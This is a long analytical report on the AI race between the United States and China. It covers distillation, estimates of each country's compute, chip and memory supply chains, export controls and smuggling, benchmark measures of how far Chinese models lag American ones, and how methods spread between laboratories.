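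If distillation saves a follower two-thirds of the compute it would otherwise need, a tenfold compute gap is effectively a 3.3-fold gap, and at Fogelson and colleagues' growth rate the lag falls from about 11 months to six. That reduction is comparable to the whole measured lag between the two countries. However, adding it to MIRI's estimates of how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls would be double-counting, because those estimates already include whatever the most efficient followers gained from distillation.

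The saving goes mostly to followers, but leading developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions or to combine several specialised models into one, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). However, *Distilled Pretraining* finds that using distillation during pretraining makes a model better at benefiting from extra inference compute but worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

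A follower can distil only from models it can use, so it has to wait for the leader to release them and then do its own training. American companies, which accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a large scale, could keep their best models private or offer them only to chosen customers. Distillation would then help followers much less, but the leaders would lose revenue that pays for their chips.

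## How much compute each country has

Countries that are behind in AI eventually get new methods, purchased data and answers distilled from leading models, but advanced chips are scarce, expensive and subject to export controls. Compute is therefore the most likely basis for a durable American lead. Most current estimates give the United States five to seven times as much compute as China, and forecasts for 2030 range from three to seventeen times as much.

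### How researchers count compute

Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip's value in this unit is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the number an H100 can perform. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. The unit doesn't account for memory, software or the connections between chips, all of which affect how much useful work a chip does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

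Most totals for AI compute start from chip sales, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures. On this basis, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Dividing that total between countries is harder, because a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company in a second and used by a company in a third. Customs records show where chips are located. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven to one, the same as Wang's figure.

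Surveys of large chip clusters also show location, but give a smaller ratio. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of about five to one. Surveys include only the clusters that researchers find, and Federal Reserve (2026) analysts treat Epoch's Chinese figures as lower bounds. The survey is also older than the customs count, and Freedom Frequency's essay says that the gap has continued to widen.

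A third way to compare countries' compute is by who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so a count by location understates what American companies control. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data to estimate China's share at about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips draw. This overstates China's share of computing power, because its chips do less work per watt.

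The ownership data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. That implies that China had about 2 million in total, or 12% of Stanford's world total, compared with 8% without the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's range for smuggling, 290,000 to 1.6 million, would put China's share between 9% and 17%.

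Counts of chips in China leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, a count by location lists them under Malaysia and a count by ownership lists them under the owner's country. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and starts from a ratio of about six to one.

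China's official figures do not help much in estimating its AI compute. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a government target of 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second, by 2025. The target counts 32-bit operations, and an H100 chip performs about thirty times as many 8-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones. It covers supercomputing centres and ordinary data centres as well as AI clusters.

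### What the leading developers have

Leading American developers mostly rent their chips. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Counts by developer are therefore rougher than counts by owner. In 2025 AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute (some of it for purposes other than AI), OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek was about as wide as the gap between America and China, or slightly wider.

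In AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and pools two-thirds of it in one national project. That project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI, without China acquiring any more chips.

The gap between developers can also widen while the national ratio stays the same. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world total by taking a rising share of it. This cannot continue for many years, because once a few developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories make more.

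Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which by the estimate above is more than half as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

### The supply chain

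Each stage in making AI chips depends on a few companies. American firms dominate design. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide most of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of these firms' leading chips. The American advantage therefore depends partly on Taiwan, which China claims, although Epoch AI estimates that China would be 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

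Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, depends increasingly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore has to print each layer in several passes on older machines, which slows production and causes more defects. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

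Memory is currently the tightest constraint on China's AI chip production. AI chips spend much of their time fetching data, so the best ones use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year, of which only 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 750,000 will use slower memory.

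The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Huawei's weaker chips would thus offset most of the narrowing in the memory gap.

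Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even with much more memory. If it smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, it would produce about 11% as much compute as Nvidia that year. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would make about seven times as many even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

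Another estimate is less favourable to Huawei. IFP, quoted by David Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. Huawei's output would be 1 to 2% of the American total, compared with Epoch AI's figure of just under 4% of Nvidia's output alone.

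China's great advantage is electricity. According to Freedom Frequency's essay, China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction and the United States has none. Plentiful power lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips with little worry about the bill, but it cannot replace chips they do not have. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. At that rate, all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 would need about 4 gigawatts, or 0.2% of the generating capacity China has added since 2020. AI Futures Project notes that the need for energy comes after the need for chips. Power would matter more if China solved its chip shortage while American developers struggled to connect new data centres to the grid.

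The United States also has more money for AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times higher there than in China, according to Stanford figures reported by Fortune (2026), though these leave out spending by the Chinese state. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Still, a lack of money may not be what holds Chinese developers back. In a 2024 interview quoted by TIME, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chips.

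| Input | United States and its suppliers | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second, leading chip in 2026 | 13.5 million billion (Nvidia B300) | 2 million billion (Huawei Ascend 950) | Epoch AI |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 224 million (TSMC) | 113 million (SMIC) | Epoch AI |
| AI chips made in 2026 | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) | Epoch AI |
| Their compute, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
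| Generating capacity added since 2020 | About 200 gigawatts | Nearly 2,000 gigawatts | Freedom Frequency |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Fortune |

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is smaller for some kinds of work. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with faster memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia buys 3.4 times as many operations but about the same memory speed, which often limits how fast a model can generate answers. Huawei also connects 384 chips into a single system, compared with Nvidia's 72, in the systems now shipping. But Huawei's software is much less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

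### Export controls

The United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2019 and to AI chips in 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years. Because the rules set limits on performance, Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked one of these, the H20. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticised the decision at the time. With official Nvidia sales on hold, Huawei became the largest source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI.

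The policy then loosened. TIME reports that rules from January 2026 could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 performs as many operations as an H100 and has more memory, so that many H200s would supply about as much compute as Huawei's entire output for the year. But *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had let in some but had not approved large-scale imports.

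Chinese companies have also obtained chips that export rules did not allow them to buy. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips through purchases by Chinese universities, shipments via Southeast Asia, and an importer that brought in $4.6 billion worth. Trade records offer independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). US prosecutors brought a $2.5 billion smuggling case in 2026, according to AEI, an American think tank.

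The newest estimate, from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, and a data centre uses about twice the power of its chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. That is above Epoch AI's median and towards the top of its range. The total is higher if the 1.5 gigawatts covers the chips alone, or if many of them are newer models that do more work per watt.

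Renting compute abroad was legal for most of this period. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers could generally use cloud compute outside China if they passed checks on who they were and what they used it for. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued an interim rule to close this route, effective 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

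### What the gap could become

Rhodium Group's two scenarios follow from choices the American government now faces. In the transactional scenario, the government sells access, letting Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces the ban on unlicensed rental, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how well Chinese factories increase chip output. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States has as China, with China's compute in brackets as a percentage of the American stock.

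| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (14) | 5 times (20) | 3 times (33) |
| Strict | 12 times (8) | 17 times (6) | 5 times (20) |

In 2027, China's compute depends mainly on its access to American chips. Chinese factories make too few chips by then for their growth rate to matter, and strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 40% less compute than the transactional policy would. Losing access has a quick effect because most of the world's AI compute is new. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate chips from the latest year make up about 60% of the total. A country that loses its supply for one year therefore falls behind immediately, even though it keeps the chips it already has.

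By 2030 the growth of Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. On the scale of 100, a transactional policy adds about 14 points to China's compute whether production grows quickly or slowly, and fast growth adds about 14 under either policy. Strict enforcement with fast growth therefore leaves the same fivefold gap as a transactional policy with slow growth. These figures assume that the American stock is the same in every scenario. Washington can decide on rental and licences from month to month, but it can influence Chinese factories only slowly, mainly through controls on equipment.

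Rhodium Group's fast-growth scenario for Chinese chip production looks very optimistic compared with Epoch AI's forecasts. For the American lead to be fivefold under strict enforcement, Chinese firms would need a fifth of the American stock of compute, nearly all of it from chips made in China. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes about a seventh as much compute as Nvidia in 2030, even if Nvidia's output stops growing in 2028, and Huawei's output in earlier years would be far smaller. Other Chinese chipmakers would add to China's total, but the American total would also include Google's and Amazon's chips. If Epoch AI is right about memory and lithography, strict enforcement would leave a gap closer to seventeenfold than to fivefold.

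Rhodium Group thinks neither policy is likely in its pure form, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will probably keep the government between the two. The possible gaps look smaller in months than they do as ratios. At the growth rate Fogelson and colleagues use, a threefold gap is a lag of about five months and a seventeenfold gap is a lag of about fourteen.

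### Do controls preserve the lead or speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Supporters of controls point to how much compute chip sales would give China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic warns that American compute could help China overtake the United States. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends strengthening controls on chipmaking equipment and closing the gaps in the controls on chips.

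Opponents argue that a ban would create the rival it is meant to prevent. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would profit from the sales, holds that tighter controls would hasten China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. The think tank CSIS argued more mildly in 2025 that controls may gain time but cannot replace investment in American research, education and the recruitment of foreign talent.

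Some evidence supports the effect that Huang describes. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's software improved because leading AI developers pushed its chips to their limits and exposed the weak points, and export controls now give Chinese developers a reason to do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI adds that this process has barely begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

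IFP answers that selling American chips to China would not slow Huawei down. Huawei already sells all it can make, because controls on equipment limit its production, and the Chinese government can guarantee it customers by restricting American chips. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong support this argument, since Beijing limited imports even when Washington allowed the sales. But this evidence is not conclusive, because Beijing might never have become so wary of American chips without years of export controls.

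The two sides are partly talking about different things. Controls on chips probably do increase demand for Huawei's products and improve its software. But for the rest of this decade, Huawei's output depends on the supply of memory and manufacturing equipment, which demand from Chinese developers can do little to increase. Refusing to sell chips therefore widens the gap in compute over that period, and the resulting gains in Chinese self-reliance are likely to come later. How much later depends partly on equipment controls. AI Futures Project thinks that China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and that strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. It also accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI systems do not begin to improve themselves rapidly until the 2030s.

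## How far apart American and Chinese models measure

At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, a fivefold to sevenfold gap in compute should put Chinese models eight to ten months behind American ones. Researchers who tested the models in 2026 found lags of five weeks to eight months. Some of that spread comes from real changes during the year, but more of it comes from differences in what they tested and how they calculated the lag.

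### Points and months

Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese models either in points on a test or as a lag in months. The lag is roughly the gap in points divided by the points the leader has been gaining each month, so when the leader speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the lag shrinks.

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best American model scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By early December, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026). The gap had grown from 3 points to 18. But Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was 95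 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, while K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind.

Part of the explanation is that Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests in its index between July and December, so a score of 47 in December doesn't mean that Moonshot's models got worse. Raschka avoided this by using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts results from different tests on one scale. On that scale K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Fable 5.2 scored 368. Anthropic's previous model had reached K3.1 Pro's level at the start of September, so the top score rose about 31 points in three months. If it had risen half as fast, the same three-month lag would have been a gap of about 15 points.

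The lag also depends on when it is measured. Between Chinese releases it grows by a day every day, and K3.1 Pro's lag had risen from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. Comparisons made at a launch therefore make the follower look closer. Raschka, however, counts from the day a developer publishes the weights, which for Kimi K3 was 11 days after the launch.

These are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking lag matters more to a government but is a forecast. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

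Chinese labs may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. By early November, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 scores within about a point of scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. If the two indices are consistent, Moonshot took about seven months to catch up.

### One scale for many tests

Developers solve most tests within a few years, so no single test can track the gap since 2023. Researchers deal with this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that the chance of success is

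1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

Item response theory comes from the scoring of school exams. Under it, a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit above that succeeds 73% of the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how this method can compare models that nobody has tested on the same questions. Epoch AI's index works similarly, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with capability.

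The seven-month average lag between 2023 and the end of 2025 comes from that index, on which the lag ranged from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also compared the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points.

Release dates in the same data suggest a slightly longer lag. The first American model to outscore Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came out 5.7 months before it. For Kimi K2.6, released in April, the gap was 5.0 months. The method of measuring the lag can therefore change the estimate by a month or more on its own.

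The gap between open and closed models is only a proxy for the gap between countries. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

### Government evaluations

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI chose its tests in advance, ran them with the same tools and budgets for every model, and gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 appeared to match American models released two months earlier.

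| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Expert-level science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| Repairing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% | 34 |
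| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% | 39 |

CAISI gave V4 an overall score of 800 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On its scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

The two private tests show a much wider gap than the well-known public ones, which is what we would expect if DeepSeek had trained V4 towards public benchmarks. But the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from a public platform, show the widest gap of all. Tests on which both models score above 90% also can't show a wide gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a completely private set of long office projects, with 1,543 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,574. Training towards benchmarks probably explains some of the difference between DeepSeek's figures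 and CAISI's, but the difficulty and type of the tasks seem to matter at least as much.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, but only on cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never took full control of its target in 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

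The assessment doesn't give the lag in months, but in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire interprets its results as a lag of about six months and puts China six to eight months behind overall. K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark and is much less certain than its other scores. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects abilities that ordinary customers cannot fully use.

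### One model, four lags

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. For example, Kimi K3's lag around the time of its release is different on each of four measures.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's index (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
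| Cyberattack tests | About 6 months | CFR |

K3 was much closer to the frontier in some fields than in others. People who compared web pages built by different models ranked K3 above every American model, but on research-level mathematics it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. An average over many fields therefore depends on how they are weighted, and no set of weights is neutral. In July the Intelligence Index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 was strong, according to scaling01. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks contained no cyber tests and little serious mathematics.

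Rankings based on votes can make the gap look even smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models effectively closed, based on a public ranking in which people choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Voters may not notice differences that matter on hard tasks. They only slightly preferred GPT-5 to its small version, although the small version scored at a level on Epoch AI's index that OpenAI had first reached nearly four months earlier. Two models can therefore be close in votes even if one is several months behind on work that is hard to do and easy to check.

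Percentage gaps in test scores have a similar problem. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench ranking, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In early October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Less than three weeks later, a new set of harder tests from Artificial Analysis produced scores of 58 and 46, a gap of 12 points, or about 21%.

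All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public first got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. A lag counted from public releases misses those roughly three and a half months. Chinese developers also use their models privately before launch, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should be added to the lag. That difference is probably weeks or a few months, since scaling01 thinks American developers do more safety testing and were holding back their strongest models in 2026.

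### Whether the gap widened in late 2026

Evidence up to the summer suggests that the lag shrank. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best comparison over time, because the same organisation ran similar tests in 2025 and 2026. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months in 2026. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven on multi-step simulated attacks. UK AISI adds that its set-up probably slightly understates what open models can do, and that the result does not predict whether they will match the large jumps it saw in American models in April 2026.

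| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber only | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open models, cyber only | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
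| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | November to December 2026 | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag fits this trend poorly. The table's rows also come from different tests, so they do not form a single series. Other estimates are too broad to settle the question. The American think tank CNAS, for example, put the lag at three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

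The Intelligence Index is the main evidence that the gap widened after the summer. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private tests in the index to 40%, so that developers could not train towards them. Version 5, announced on 27 October, was the first to rely mostly on private data (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists its nine tests, which include long office projects, changes to real software and scientific work on a computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth under the old version and twelfth under the new one by early December. Much of the gap's growth from 3 points in July to 12 at the end of October must come from the new tests, although American developers also released stronger models in that period.

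The increase after October is harder to dismiss because the tests stayed nearly the same. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), the best American score rose by 7 points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1, widening the gap from 12 to 18. By then, American companies held all top ten places. But this increase reflects one burst of American releases, and Chinese developers have had little time to respond. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

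Such bursts have happened before. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and compares open and closed models in each on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. In every era a closed model jumped ahead, and open models then caught up in about half the time they had taken in the era before. Three eras are a short record, and open versus closed is not the same as Chinese versus American, since the first open model the paper finds approaching the frontier was Meta's Llama 2. But given this pattern, a wider gap just after a burst of releases is weak evidence of a lasting change.

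Trend-line forecasts of the gap have done poorly. In July the trend on the Intelligence Index implied that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027, but by December the gap on that index was far wider. The trend on Epoch AI's index implied that China would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, a date that was probably too late.

The lag on broad tests most likely shrank by a month or two between 2025 and the middle of 2026, to between four and eight months. The gap in points has grown since then, but it is too early to know whether the lag has. Fable 5.2 set the current record in November, so a Chinese model should match it around June 2027 if the lag equals its average since 2023. If none does until the autumn, the lag will have widened.

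Even an exact measurement of the lag would not show what causes it. A follower that did all its own research at the leader's speed would have the same test scores over time as the follower in Gan's example, which makes most of its progress by copying. If the leader stopped, the independent follower would close an eight-month gap in eight months, while the copying follower would take sixteen. No leading developer has stopped for long enough to show which follower China resembles.

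## How methods and skills pass between laboratories

The routes by which methods and skills travel between laboratories, and the speed at which they do, give some indication of whether Chinese developers keep pace by copying. Benchmark scores cannot show this. Under a test proposed by Epoch AI, a route narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute much more than it helps those with a lot. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

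### Papers, open weights and people

Published methods are available to everyone at once, though developers often wait until their next model to use them. DeepSeek published two influential ones in 2024. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from February, is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict how well an attempt should score, and GRPO avoids that extra computation. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), from May, compresses the information a running model stores about earlier text, which would otherwise take up a lot of a chip's memory. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Mistral used it in Large 3 that December. Nvidia has trained some of its models with GRPO.

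These methods spread from a developer short of chips to others with more. Epoch AI doubts that compute-saving innovations favour followers overall. Followers have more reason to try risky ideas for saving compute, because they are short of it and a failed idea wastes less compute in their smaller training runs. But developers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some ideas, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more as training runs grow. Scaling laws and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute. Publishing methods therefore probably leaves the gap between leaders and followers as it is or widens it slightly.

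Open weights spread faster than methods because anyone can run a model on the day its developer releases it. They now flow largely from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. The leading American companies gain little from the weights themselves because their own models are better. Smaller American firms gain more, and so do other Chinese developers, who can build on each other's work instead of repeating it. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, several other Chinese developers also released model weights, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed. This trend could reverse, since by April 2026 Alibaba was releasing most of its models but keeping the best closed.

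Researchers carry skills that papers leave out, and they move in both directions between the United States and China. By Epoch AI's figures, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So far this movement has favoured the United States, although fewer foreign experts now arrive. China has a large pool of researchers of its own. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at a leading AI conference in 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

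### Rebuilding a method from hints

Even when a developer keeps a method secret, its rivals learn that the method works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because a laboratory that sees another succeed will try harder to do the same.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won an international competition in late 2020. A small team of academics knew its broad design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. About seven months later, in July 2021, they published their own version, RoseTTAFold, on the same day that DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

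The method behind reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other developers followed within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. However, this comparison may not show how much less computation it takes to rebuild a method, because the US government alleges that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American models' outputs.

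Epoch AI doubts that a follower can make up for a tenfold gap in compute by reproducing the leader's methods. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also copy followers' methods. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%, an effect that looks too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

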